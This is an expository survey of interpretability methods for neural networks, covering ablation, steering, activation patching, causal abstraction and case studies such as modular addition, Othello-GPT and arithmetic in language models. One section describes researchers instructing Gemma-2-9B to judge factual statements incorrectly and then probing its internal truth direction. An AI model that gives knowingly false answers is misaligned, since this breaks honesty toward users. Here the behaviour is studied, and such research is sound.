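Removing h2 from the exclusive-or network changes the answer for (1,1) from 0 to 1 and leaves the other three unchanged, so the network uses h2 for that input. An unchanged answer doesn't prove that a feature is unused. If the network had two copies of h2, each with a weight of −1 into the output, it would still compute exclusive-or, and its answers would change only if both copies were removed. A changed answer can also mislead, if the removal damages other features that overlap with w. Tiwari and colleagues cite a 2025 requirement that such interventions be complete, leaving nothing of the target, and selective, leaving unrelated information intact.

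Steering adds a multiple of a direction v, with a number α setting the strength:

h′ = h + α·v

Like a successful edit to the weights, changing an activation can show that the change brings out a behaviour, but not that the network normally produces the behaviour that way. For the input (1,1), adding 1 to h1 changes the output to 1, but the resulting activation, (2,1), is one that no input produces. Harradon, Druce and Ruttenberg (2018), in *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations*, warned that direct changes can break the usual correlations within a layer, and that the output may then be misleading.

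In a swap, also called activation patching or an interchange intervention, the analyst runs the network on a source input and copies part of the activation into a run on a base input. Because the copied value comes from a known input, the analyst can use the feature's supposed meaning to predict what the output should become. The network itself produced the copied value, but it may never produce that value together with the rest of the base activation.

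### A swap worked by hand

With (0,0) as the base input, the exclusive-or network has the hidden activation (0,0) and outputs 0. The source input (1,1) has the hidden activation (1,1). Copying only h1 from the source into the base gives (1,0), so h1 − h2 is 1 and the output changes to 1. The rule "OR but not AND" predicts this, because OR is now true, as for (1,1), and AND is still false, as for (0,0). Without the swap, the network outputs 0 for both inputs, so the new output cannot simply have been copied from the source.

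The same test gives a different result in the wiring with one hidden unit for "x1 without x2" and another for "x2 without x1". There, the inputs (0,0) and (1,1) both produce the hidden activation (0,0), so copying any part of one activation into the other leaves the output at 0. A single swap can therefore distinguish two wirings that no test of inputs and outputs could.

Copying h2 instead of h1 gives the activation (0,1), which would mean that AND is true and OR is false. The output is 0, as the rule predicts. But no input puts the network in this state, so this swap is weaker evidence about how the network normally works.

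### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is a general definition of what these swaps test. The analyst writes the proposed algorithm as a causal model, which is a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from others. For exclusive-or, the model computes OR and AND from the inputs, then computes the answer from OR and AND. Two maps connect it to the network. Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, call them the state map τ, which translates activations into values of the model's variables, and the intervention map ω, which translates a change to the network into a change to the model. The model M is a causal abstraction of the network N if, for every input x and every allowed intervention i,

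τ(N_i(x)) = M_ω(i)(x)

Changing the network and then translating the result into the model's variables gives the same values as making the corresponding change in the model.

Large networks allow too many interventions to check every one, so researchers usually report the share of swaps after which the network and the causal model give the same output. The standard name for this share is interchange intervention accuracy, or swap accuracy for short. With four inputs, there are 16 pairs of base and source. If h1 stands for OR, the causal model correctly predicts the network's output for all 16.

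An analyst might think that h1 stands for x1, since the two are equal for three of the four inputs, and that the network combines this value with x2 to get the answer. For the base (0,1) and the source (1,1), the analyst's model takes x1 = 1 from the source and x2 = 1 from the base, and predicts 0. In the network, h1 is 1 and h2 is 0, so the output is 1. Over all 16 pairs, the analyst's model is right nine times, or 56%, which is little better than guessing.

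### Learning which directions to swap

Swapping single units fails when features lie along other directions. In 2023 Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search, which learns the directions to swap. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, describe the method. If h_b is the base activation and h_s the source activation, the swap is

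h′ = h_b + Rᵀ(R·h_s − R·h_b)

R is a matrix whose k rows are unit vectors at right angles to each other. R·h gives the activation's components along those k directions. The part in brackets is the difference between the source's components and the base's. Multiplying by Rᵀ turns that difference back into a change in the activation. Everything outside the k directions stays the same.

The layer described earlier stores two on-off features, a and b, as a + b in one unit and a − b in the other. In this example, the base has only b on, with activation (1, −1), and the source has only a on, with activation (1, 1). Swapping the first unit changes nothing, while swapping the second gives (1, 1), which switches a on but also switches b off. If R instead has the single row (0.71, 0.71), which is the direction for a, the swap replaces the base's component along that direction, 0, with the source's,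 1.41. This adds (1, 1) to the base and gives (2, 0), the activation for both features on, so the swap has switched a on and left b unchanged.

The search keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts R to minimise the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the network, after the swap, assigns to the output the causal model predicts. Because the search chooses R to make the network's output match that prediction, success on the swaps used for fitting is weak evidence, and the test should use other inputs.

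### Decodable but inert, influential but hard to decode

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) compares probes with swaps in a 12-layer vision transformer that counts objects. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and processes each patch as a token, together with a CLS token that gathers information for the final answer. Huang and Chang trained theirs on pictures of black squares and rectangles, with 100 pictures for each count from 1 to 10, until it was 100% accurate on both training and test pictures.

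Researchers fitted linear probes at each layer to predict the number of objects in a picture from a single token. They also swapped tokens between pictures with different numbers of objects.

| Token and layers | Can a probe read the count? | Effect of a swap |
|---|---|---|
| Object, early | Poorly | Adding or hiding an object changes the answer |
| Object, middle | Better, but not precisely | The answer moves towards the source's count |
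| Object, final | Over 90% accuracy | None |
| CLS, middle | Over 90% accuracy | None |
| CLS, final | Yes | The answer changes to the source's count |

The result for object tokens in the middle layers is the most surprising. Huang and Chang copied the activation of a square that appeared in both pictures from the picture with two objects into the picture with one. The network's answer changed from 1 to 2, so the square's token must have carried information about the rest of the picture. They report that the general pattern held across 20 pairs.

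This does not quite show that a network can use a count that nobody can decode. Success on the probe required identifying the exact count among ten possibilities, while the swap could work with only enough information to tell one object from two. A rough signal for "more than one" would therefore be too imprecise for the probe but could still change the answer. In another test, copying the rectangle from a picture with three objects into a picture with only the rectangle raised the answer to 2 but never to 3, which fits this explanation. The probes were also trained on only about 750 pictures, with activations of 768 numbers, so their results may understate how well a linear readout could do.

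The cases where swaps had no effect also have more than one explanation. In the standard design, the classifier reads only the CLS token, so object tokens cannot affect the answer after the last attention layer, however well they represent the count. Huang and Chang suggest that attention is still writing new information into the CLS token in the middle layers. Later layers could then overwrite a count swapped in there. They present this account of how the count travels as preliminary.

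### Inside a truth probe

Tiwari and colleagues looked for a similar gap inside a single probe. They instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a small language model, to answer incorrectly when judging factual statements "True" or "False". At layer 20, a single direction separated true statements from false ones with an AUC of 0.98. They used a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 entries to divide this direction into smaller features.

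One ranking orders the entries by the size of w·d_i, which measures how closely entry i's direction d_i lines up with the probe's direction w. The second orders them by how steeply the model's preference for "True" over "False" changes with the entry's activity. Only two entries appeared in the top 16 of both rankings. That is far more than the 0.02 expected by chance, but the other 14 entries most aligned with the probe were outside the top 16 of the second ranking.

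To remove a set of entries S, they subtracted each one's activity f_i times its direction:

h′ = h − Σ f_i·d_i, summed over the entries in S

The shared entries ranked high on both measures, and the two rankings were long enough to have 16 entries in common. The table gives averages over five repetitions, each with 600 statements.

| Removed from the activation | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| The whole probe direction | 18.1% |
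| 16 shared entries | 12.1% |
| The 16 entries most aligned with the probe | 6.8% |
| 16 random entries | 0.7% |

In Tiwari and colleagues' main experiment, removing shared entries changed 13% to 27% of answers, depending on the number removed. Removing probe-only entries, which ranked high for the probe but not for the model, changed 6%, and removing random entries changed 1%. The model still always answered "True" or "False". When they ranked the entries on half of the statements and tested removal on the other half, shared entries still changed more answers than probe-only entries, but by a smaller margin (12.2% against 8.5%).

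The shared entries had an advantage because the ranking by slope had already selected them for their influence on the answer. But this can't fully explain their effect, since removing the top entries by slope alone changed only 5.4% of answers. Tiwari and colleagues also chose 16 entries by how much they contributed to the probe's reading, which depends on their activity as well as their alignment. Removing these changed 17.6% of answers, more than removing the shared entries did. So a probe can help identify features that the model uses, if the analyst also checks how active they are.

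It is less clear that the model uses the shared entries as their supposed meaning predicts. Removing 16 of them from runs on 800 statements changed 86 of the model's 710 "True" answers to "False" (12%), but only four "False" answers to "True" (4%). If the entries meant "this statement is true" and the model was following its instruction to answer incorrectly, removing them should have made "True" more common. This prediction isn't firm, because the model still answered correctly 40% of the time. Still, the result fits "these features push the model to say 'True'" better than it fits a representation of truth that the model uses to give wrong answers.

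Removing more entries did not always change more answers. The share of changed answers rose to 31% with 96 shared entries removed, then fell to 10% with all 126 removed, because the lowest-ranked ones pushed the answer the opposite way. Removing a group therefore shows only the combined effect of its entries. The study covers one layer of one model, so we don't know how common any of this is.

### When steering is unreliable

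The usual way of constructing a steering direction helps explain why steering sometimes fails. Researchers take pairs of answers, one showing the behaviour and one not, and average the differences in activations across pairs. If two pairs give the differences (1, 2) and (1, −2), the average is (1, 0), which captures only what the pairs have in common. Its cosine similarity with each difference is 0.45, so steering along it leaves out most of what separated the answers in either pair.

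This fits Braun's finding that steering tended to be more reliable when the differences pointed the same way. It also tended to be more reliable when the steering direction better separated activations with the behaviour from those without it. Reliability matters because steering that works on average may still do nothing for some inputs and have the opposite effect on others. Strong steering can also make the text worse, and changing the prompt can stop a direction from working.

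Braun also compared directions built from seven kinds of prompt. The directions for the same behaviour differed but worked about equally well overall. Successful steering therefore doesn't show that the network represents the behaviour along that particular direction.

### Can any network be matched to any algorithm?

Swap tests depend on a mapping between the network and the algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, argue that the tests lose their meaning if the mapping can be as complicated as the analyst likes:

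1. A network implements an algorithm if some mapping makes interventions on the network match interventions on the algorithm.
2. The definition does not require a linear mapping, and some features do seem to have a non-linear form.
3. If the mapping can be any reversible function, then under fairly weak assumptions one exists for any network and any algorithm.
4. So the existence of such a mapping tells us nothing about how the network works.

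Sutter and colleagues prove the third step. They assume, among other things, that different inputs produce different activations and that every output has some activation that produces it. Roughly, the mapping can then run the algorithm itself. It can identify the input from the activation, compute the algorithm's variables, apply the swap, compute the algorithm's new output, and select an activation that makes the network produce that output.

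Another test used a task in which a language model has to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". With non-linear mappings, language models with random weights reached 100% swap accuracy, although they could not do the task. Large probes raise a similar worry because they can learn random labels. As the language models were trained, simpler mappings became enough for a perfect score, which suggests that training built some of the structure that the mapping had previously supplied.

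The assumption that different inputs produce different activations excludes some cases. In the exclusive-or wiring where (0,0) and (1,1) have the same hidden activation, no mapping, however complicated, can recover OR from that layer. But such exact coincidences are probably rare in large networks, whose activations can take a huge number of values.

A common reply is to allow only linear mappings, such as the rotations in distributed alignment search. Sutter and colleagues accept that this avoids the problem. A rotation can select a direction that already holds a value, but it cannot compute exclusive-or for the network. However, the test now assumes linear features, so it will miss any algorithm whose variables have another form, such as positions stored in concentric layers. The paper's title calls this a dilemma because, without the linear restriction, there is no principled way to decide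 how much complexity to allow for the sake of accuracy.

Testing on new inputs would catch a mapping that had memorised the right outcome for each training swap, but not one that had learned to carry out the algorithm with no help from the network. As with probes, it seems more informative to see whether the same kind of mapping does as well on a copy of the network with random weights.

### Several explanations that pass every test

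Limiting the mapping does not guarantee a single explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks on simple logical functions and kept them small enough to test candidate explanations exhaustively. Their argument also has four steps:

1. Researchers accept an explanation of a network's behaviour if it passes certain tests, such as perfect swap accuracy.
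2. Two explanations are incompatible if they address the same behaviour with the same kind of simplification but name different algorithms, or put the same algorithm in different places.
3. In small trained networks, incompatible explanations pass the tests perfectly.
4. So passing the tests does not show that an explanation is the right one.

One of the networks computed exclusive-or with two hidden layers of three units each. Méloux and colleagues tried only two candidate algorithms, and each had perfect swap accuracy in several places. They also tried the reverse order, first finding circuits (parts of the network that compute exclusive-or on their own) and then interpreting the units. Many circuits worked perfectly, and the units of each circuit could be consistently interpreted as logic gates in several ways.

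The hand-built network with OR and AND is ambiguous too. Its hidden activations (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1) could stand for the number of 1s in the input, with the output firing when the number is one. Swapping the whole layer perfectly confirms both this account and "OR but not AND". Swapping h1 or h2 alone can produce (0,1), which doesn't correspond to any number of 1s, and this gives some reason to prefer OR and AND. But (0,1) never occurs in normal use, so a defender of the counting account could reasonably ignore it.

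Méloux and colleagues argue that when science has several good explanations of the same thing, they usually serve different purposes or describe different levels of detail, and that their own work held both constant. More than one of their explanations may still be true. Exclusive-or needs only two hidden units, and their network had six, so it might contain several working versions of the computation. In that case the tests are right to accept more than one explanation, and it is a mistake to expect a single answer.

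Méloux and colleagues suggest that we may not need a unique explanation, and that one could be good enough if it predicts the network's behaviour or lets people control it. That standard is reasonable for many purposes, but accepting it means giving up the claim that the network uses this rule instead of another that passes the same tests. Those who want to keep the claim need stricter tests, or several kinds of test. New inputs can help in large networks, where researchers try only a sample of swaps and an explanation may fit the sample by luck. They can't help with exclusive-or, because the researchers had already used all four possible inputs.

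### Finding the causal model instead of guessing it

Swap tests also require someone to propose a causal model to test. This is easy for addition, but Saulus and colleagues point out that nobody could do it for a network that predicts how proteins fold.

In 2018, Harradon and colleagues tried to learn a causal model of an image classifier. They trained autoencoders at three or four depths of the classifier to compress its activations into a few features that people might recognise. The rebuilt activations had to lead to nearly the same classification as the originals. They then changed the features, recorded the effects and fitted the causal model to the results. They hoped that making the changes through an autoencoder would preserve the usual correlations within a layer and so avoid activations that no input could produce.

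Pîslar and colleagues still begin with guesses but allow different guesses for different inputs. They trained GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, to add three numbers, X, Y and Z, and looked for intermediate results with distributed alignment search. They could find X, Y and Z separately up to layer 4, but only the total by layer 11. Between those layers, no informative causal model passed every swap, though "X + Y first, then Z" did better than the other two orders. This makes sense because GPT-2 has access to X but not yet to Z when it processes Y.

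A partial score is hard to interpret. If 70% of swaps succeed, the causal model might be mostly right or completely misleading. One solution assigns each input to the causal model that best predicts the results of the swaps, and assigns the rest to a trivial model that specifies no intermediate steps. Because the trivial model always passes, the useful measure is the share of inputs that don't need it.

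On a logic task with 64 possible inputs, each causal model alone covered at most 50% of the inputs when perfect swap accuracy was required, while one combination of models covered 75% and another 88%. When the requirement was only 80%, single models covered all the inputs and combining them gave no advantage. The combined models are more accurate descriptions, but inputs are assigned to models based on the swap results. The description therefore doesn't explain why the network would treat those inputs differently, and it gives no information about untested inputs.

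In June 2026, Saulus and colleagues published a method meant to work without guesses. They assume that units influence each other through a small number of factors, since many units may have the same causes and effects. Their method looks for the connections from units to factors, and from factors to later units, that best predict the activations. To rule out equally good alternatives, they assume that each factor has at least one unit that feeds only into it and at least one that depends only on it. They prove that the factors of such a system form a causal abstraction of it, and that the pattern of connections is then unique apart from the order of the factors.

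On artificial data with known factors, the average correlation between the learned factors and the true ones was 0.83 in the cases where theory allows a perfect 1. In the set-ups shown in detail, scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.93. Mixing the factors with a random rotation still gave 0.58 to 0.70, so the improvement is real but smaller than the raw scores suggest.

They then trained five small networks, each with 96 hidden units, to decide whether a number up to a million is divisible by 6. A person would check divisibility by 2 and by 3. They used the method to look for three factors in the activations, without specifying these concepts. They scored the factors with a measure of dependence that also detects nonlinear relationships. The average score was 0.72 for the expected concepts and 0.07 for controls such as divisibility by 5, 7 or 11. One factor had an ordinary correlation of 0.80 with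 divisibility by 2.

These controls are fairly easy to beat, because the answer depends on divisibility by 2 and 3 but not by 5, 7 or 11. If all numbers are equally common, a factor that only tracked the network's answer would have a correlation of 0.45 with divisibility by 2 and 0.63 with divisibility by 3. The 0.80 for divisibility by 2 is well above 0.45, so it is good evidence of a separate feature. For divisibility by 3, the score was only 0.32 on the broader measure. The networks may not represent it separately, and Saulus and colleagues mention that the networks may instead have learned a shortcut that works only up to a million.

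The method also requires the number of factors to be set in advance, and three was a natural choice only because people already understand the task. Saulus and colleagues have not yet tested whether changing a discovered factor changes the network's answer as expected. Until they do, the 0.80 correlation is evidence that the networks have formed a feature for divisibility by 2, but not that the networks use it.

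## Networks put to the test: rules recovered, heuristics found

Divisibility by 6 has a known rule, so Saulus and colleagues could compare the factors they extracted with it. Modular addition, legal moves in Othello, planetary orbits, two-digit sums and hidden Markov models also have known rules. In each case, researchers have been able to ask whether a trained network does the task in the known way, in some other way, or by combining many partial rules.

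### Adding on a circle

Modular addition wraps around like a clock, where three hours after ten is one. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. They trained it on only 30% of the possible pairs, but it eventually answered nearly all the others correctly.

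They claim that the network adds angles. If P is the number we divide by, each input a has the angle w·a, where w = 2πk/P. The whole number k, called the frequency, is how many times the numbers 0 to P − 1 go round the circle. The algorithm has four steps:

1. The embedding turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b into cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The attention layer and the MLP combine these into the cosine and sine of the summed angle:
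   - cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)
   - sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)
3. For each possible answer c, the output weights compute cos(w(a+b−c)), which is largest when c is the right answer.
4. The network adds up these scores for several frequencies and chooses the answer with the highest total.

If P = 5 and k = 1, neighbouring numbers are 72° apart. In the sum 3 + 4, the number 3 is at 216°, with cosine −0.81 and sine −0.59, and 4 is at 288°, with cosine 0.31 and sine −0.95. Step 2 gives a cosine of (−0.81)(0.31) − (−0.59)(−0.95) = −0.81 and a sine of (−0.59)(0.31) + (−0.81)(−0.95) = 0.59. This is the point at 144°, the position of 2, which is the remainder when 7 is divided by 5. The scores for the answers 0 to 4 are −0.81, 0.31, 1, 0.31 and −0.81.

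With 113 possible answers, a single frequency can barely separate the right answer from some wrong ones. At frequency 14, the right answer scores 1 and an answer off by eight scores 0.998. The network used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and the answer off by eight scores 1.4.

Nanda and colleagues found that the output weights read almost entirely from ten directions in the MLP's activations, one for the cosine and one for the sine at each frequency. The activations along these directions matched the formulas in step 2 closely, with 93% to 98% of their variation explained. To see whether the network uses these features, they changed parts of it and measured the loss:

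| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 of the 512 MLP units with formulas in sines and cosines | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the output scores | 0.00000007 |
| Keep only the ten directions in the MLP's activations | 0.00000012 |
| Remove those ten directions | 5.27 |

Without those ten directions, the network does worse than it would by giving every answer the same probability, which would produce a loss of 4.73. Keeping only those directions slightly improves the network's performance.

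This is about the strongest evidence available for the assumption, because it supports all five claims in one network. The features are simple and located in known places, a short rule connects them, and the analysts found them after training. But the features are simple only for a network. A person adding 80 and 50 modulo 113 would subtract 113 from 130 and would not need the cosine of fourteen times an angle. To recover the features and the rule, the analysts also had to recognise the periodic patterns and know the trigonometry.

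The features also developed before they showed in the network's behaviour. Early in training, the network memorised its examples and did badly on new pairs. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, its loss on new pairs hardly moved, but the loss of a version restricted to the five frequencies was already falling. The network suddenly began to succeed on new pairs later, as training removed what it had memorised.

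### A second algorithm, or the same one?

Step 2 multiplies something that depends on a by something that depends on b. A layer that adds and clips can't easily do this, but attention can, because it multiplies activations by weights that depend on the input. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared networks with ordinary attention to networks whose attention was fixed at constant values, using remainders after division by 59. Both kinds placed the numbers on circles and answered perfectly. Zhong and colleagues concluded that the networks with ordinary attention use the algorithm above, which they call the Clock, and that the others use a different one, the Pizza.

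The Pizza algorithm starts by averaging the two points. In the example with five numbers, the average for 3 and 4 is (−0.25, −0.77), at an angle of 252°. The pair 1 and 1 also gives the answer 2, and its average lies in the opposite direction, at 72°. The averages for all pairs with the answer 2 lie on this line through the centre, and each other answer has its own line.

The network then has to double the angle, since twice 252° and twice 72° both come to 144°, the position of 2. Absolute values are enough, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. A ReLU layer can compute an absolute value with two units, one for the positive and one for the negative part.

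The weakness of this method is that the average may land near the centre, where the lines meet. On a clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other and so are 2 and 8. Both pairs average to the centre, so a single circle cannot separate the answers 8 and 10. In general, the score for an answer has an extra factor that depends on how far apart the inputs are:

score = |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

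Zhong and colleagues isolated individual circles in a network with fixed attention. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the network's scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula. The network was right on 33% of inputs with a single circle and 91% with three, so it was using several circles to correct errors that each would make alone. When the researchers varied the strength of attention, networks switched fairly sharply from one algorithm to the other.

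Zhong and colleagues also found that many networks did neither. Among the one-layer transformers with perfect validation accuracy, only 34% had circular embeddings, and for networks with two to four layers the share was between 6% and 12%. Some networks placed the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026), by contrast, describes the circle as a robust regularity across studies of modular addition. Their strict test may explain part of the difference. It required the four main directions of variation to be almost perfect waves, so a network with one good circle and some less regular structure would fail.

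Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are really the same algorithm. They looked at the first MLP layer just before its ReLU, where each unit's value is approximately a wave in a plus a wave in b:

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

If φ and ψ are equal in every unit, the layer depends only on the sum of the two embedded points, which is the Pizza's starting point. If they are unrelated, the layer keeps a and b separate. Neither case gives the Clock's summed angle. Across hundreds of trained networks, φ and ψ were nearly always close to equal in the transformers, whether attention was ordinary or fixed. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also downloaded one network of each type published by Zhong's group and found the Pizza's disc in both.

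This is good evidence against the idea that attention computes the summed angle before the MLP. It is weaker evidence that the networks do the same thing overall, because their output scores differ. Zhong and colleagues' two example networks scored 0.85 and 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1, where a higher number means that the right answer's score depends less on the distance between the inputs. The earlier ablation results still hold, because they mostly concern the MLP's activations after the ReLU, and clipping a sum of two waves can itself produce the products in step 2. So an analyst could correctly identify the cosine of the summed angle in a layer but misunderstand how the network computed it.

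*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes both types of network more abstractly, as approximating the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders under several divisors. Each frequency narrows down the answer, and only the correct answer fits all the frequencies. Whether the networks share an algorithm therefore depends partly on how much detail counts as part of the algorithm. Méloux and colleagues found a similar problem with exclusive-or.

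### The Othello board

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) introduced Othello-GPT, a transformer that learned to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, with no mention of a board or discs in its training data. According to *From States to Dynamics* (2026), the model has eight layers and 25 million parameters and was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves.

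In the original study, only non-linear probes could recover the board from the network's activations. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) relabelled the discs as "mine" and "yours". The table gives each probe's accuracy on the 64 squares.

| Probe | First layer probed | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear: black, white or empty | 62.2% | 75.0% |
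| Non-linear: black, white or empty | 63.4% | 98.7% |
| Linear: mine, yours or empty | 90.9% | 99.6% |

The linear colour probe fails because colour is an exclusive-or of ownership and turn, up to a negation. A disc is black if it is mine and black is to move, or if it is yours and white is to move. No weighted sum of ownership and turn can compute this, a long-known limit of linear models. The probe's 75% accuracy is close to what it would get by recognising every empty square and guessing the colour of every disc. Discs cover about 54% of the squares on average over a full game, so such a probe would be right about 73% of the time.

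The usual worry is that much of this could be easy to read from the move list. Always choosing a square's most common state is right 61.8% of the time. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) recounts that the original non-linear probes had an error rate of 26.2% on an untrained network and 1.7% on the trained one. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) uses a stricter baseline, the accuracy someone could reach in predicting the board without computing any flips. The linear probe for ownership, at 98.6%, closed 92% of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score. The network must therefore track most of the flips, which are the difficult part of predicting the board.

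Other networks give similar results. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that the ownership probe succeeds even on a one-layer version of Othello-GPT. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* repeats the modelling with seven families of language model, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and describes its evidence for an internal board as more direct than earlier evidence.

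Interventions show that Othello-GPT uses its internal representation of the board to predict moves. Nanda and colleagues took 1,000 positions and, to change the owner of one disc in each, pushed the residual stream along the direction for the other owner. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting as errors both illegal moves it predicted and legal moves it missed. The push reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Erasing a disc reduced it from 2.73 to 0.02. They had to intervene at enough layers, possibly because later layers can still use information that earlier ones wrote.

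Different parts of the board state become readable at different points in the network. A played square can never become empty again, so to tell which squares are empty, the network only has to look up which moves have been played. A probe identified empty squares with 77% accuracy before the first attention layer and 99% just after it. The network also has a direction for "this disc has just flipped", and subtracting it reduced errors relative to the unflipped board from 1.69 to 0.49. This feature was unexpected, because an eight-layer transformer cannot update a board one move at a time through a 60-move game.

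Nanda and colleagues tested the natural assumption that the network works out the board before applying the rule for legal moves. They compared the earliest layer at which probes read the whole board correctly with the earliest at which the output weights gave the right moves. From about the middle of the game, the right moves sometimes appeared at an earlier layer than the full board, and more often towards the end. This still happened when the probes had to be correct only on the squares that make each move legal. Yet changing the represented board late in the game still changed the predictions, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99. They suggest that the network has more than one way of reaching its answer. When the board is nearly full, most empty squares may be legal moves, in which case something simpler than the full rule would often be enough.

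*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from a 2024 research programme, finds evidence that the network computes the board state with many independent decision rules, each covering a small part of the board. Its best guess is that the network uses only these rules, though it cannot rule out a single succinct algorithm alongside them.

Training could plausibly produce this. A person can use one rule for legal moves that covers every square and direction, but a network could store each pattern separately, such as "A1 is empty, B1 is yours and C1 is mine". There are only 960 such patterns on the board, leaving out the four central squares, which are never empty. A transformer with a residual stream of 512 numbers usually has 2,048 units in each MLP, so one layer would have room for all 960. Such a network would resemble the phrase book that Fodor and Pylyshyn described, but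 it would work perfectly because it would cover every possible pattern.

*Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* proposes a theory of how the MLP layers compute which discs flip, then disproves it. The paper presents this as mild evidence against the idea that single units carry out interpretable rules, but it tested only one specific set of rules. It also proposes, as a rough approximation, that attention layers copy each disc's colour from earlier moves.

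The Othello results therefore strongly support the claims about presence, simplicity and location, as well as recovery once someone had thought of the right labels. They support a weaker version of the claim about rules, in which the features cause the output but the relations between them may be many and local rather than compact.

### Orbits without Newton's law

Kepler could predict where a planet would be without knowing what moved it. Newton later explained the same orbits with a law of force, F = G·m1·m2/r², where m1 and m2 are the masses of two bodies and r is the distance between them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law. They trained a transformer on simulated solar systems, and it accurately predicted the paths of planets in new systems.

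Vafa and colleagues tested the model by training it on a new task rather than by reading its activations. They reasoned that a model which already works with Newton's law should easily learn other tasks that depend on it. They trained the model a little further to predict the force on a planet, then used a program to search for the formula that best described its predictions. The formulas bore little resemblance to Newton's law, and different samples of solar systems gave different formulas. They conclude that the model behaves as if it had learned heuristics specific to its original task. They also tested networks trained on Othello, which after further training tended to produce boards that were wrong but allowed the right next moves.

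That last result can be consistent with the probes and interventions because the tests measure different things. A probe tests whether the board is in the activations. Further training tests whether the network readily builds on it, which it might not do even when a probe finds the board there.

The stronger objection to the orbit study is that predicting an orbit doesn't require a force. A planet circling a star follows an ellipse, and a handful of earlier positions is enough to fix it. A model that fitted ellipses would have found a true and compact rule, Kepler's, and would still fail this test. The result is therefore good evidence that the model does not rely on Newton's law, but weaker evidence that it has no general rule at all. (If the model had a consistent rule of some other kind, one might still hope for the same wrong formula each time.)

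The information about force was available, since a planet's acceleration is roughly x(t+1) − 2x(t) + x(t−1). Three successive positions along a line, such as 10, 13 and 15, give 15 − 26 + 10 = −1. A probe might well find acceleration in the hidden layers, and a swap could then test whether the predicted path depends on it. Further training tests the original hidden layers less directly than an intervention would, because it also changes the weights, so a failure may partly reflect how that training went.

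### Spirals and heuristics in language models

Language models learn arithmetic from text, along with other skills. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) reports that the models it studied represent numbers on a spiral, which combines a straight line for size with circles for repeating properties such as the last digit. According to Lee and colleagues, these models were GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B. Interventions suggested that the models use the spiral to add, and Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that they add the angles much as the Clock does.

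For 36 + 58, a circle that repeats every ten numbers puts 36 at 216° and 58 at 288°. The angles add up to 504°, which is 144° after a full turn, the position of numbers ending in 4. If the straight part of the spiral narrows the answer to between 90 and 98, only 94 fits both.

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) seems to give the opposite account. It traces arithmetic to a sparse set of MLP units, each of which responds to a pattern in the numbers and raises the scores of matching answers. One unit might respond when the result is in a certain range, and another when it has a certain last digit. No single unit is reliable, but several at once raise the score of the right answer. The paper calls this a bag of heuristics, in contrast to a general algorithm.

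The two accounts are more compatible than they sound, because they describe different parts of the model. Suppose a unit measures position on the ten-number circle along the direction for 4 and fires only above 0.9. It fires for numbers ending in 4, which have a value of 1, but not for those ending in 3 or 5, which have a value of 0.81. On its own, this unit is a heuristic about last digits, but it also reads from the spiral. Many such units together could turn the position of 94 on the spiral into the word "94".

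They would conflict if the last-digit units did not get their information from the summed angle. A model could learn separately that 6 and 8 give 4, that 7 and 7 give 4, and so on, and then the sums would have no common cause of the kind Davies requires. One way to check is to rotate the point for 58 by 36° on the ten-number circle and leave the rest of the spiral unchanged. If the model adds angles, the last digit of 36 + 58 should change from 4 to 5, and the same rotation should add one to the last digit in other sums. A look-up table would not be expected to produce such a uniform change.

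### Predicting from a hidden state

In the studies so far, researchers guessed the algorithm and then looked for it. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compares several candidate algorithms on a harder task, predicting the output of a hidden Markov model. Such a model has a hidden state that changes at random and produces a visible symbol at each step.

Suppose a process has two hidden states, A and B. At each step, it stays in the same state 90% of the time, and each state produces its own letter, "a" or "b", 60% of the time. If we begin with no idea of the state, seeing one "a" makes state A 60% likely, and seeing three in a row makes it 73% likely, so a good predictor has to combine evidence over time. If each state were independent of the last, the earlier letters would be useless.

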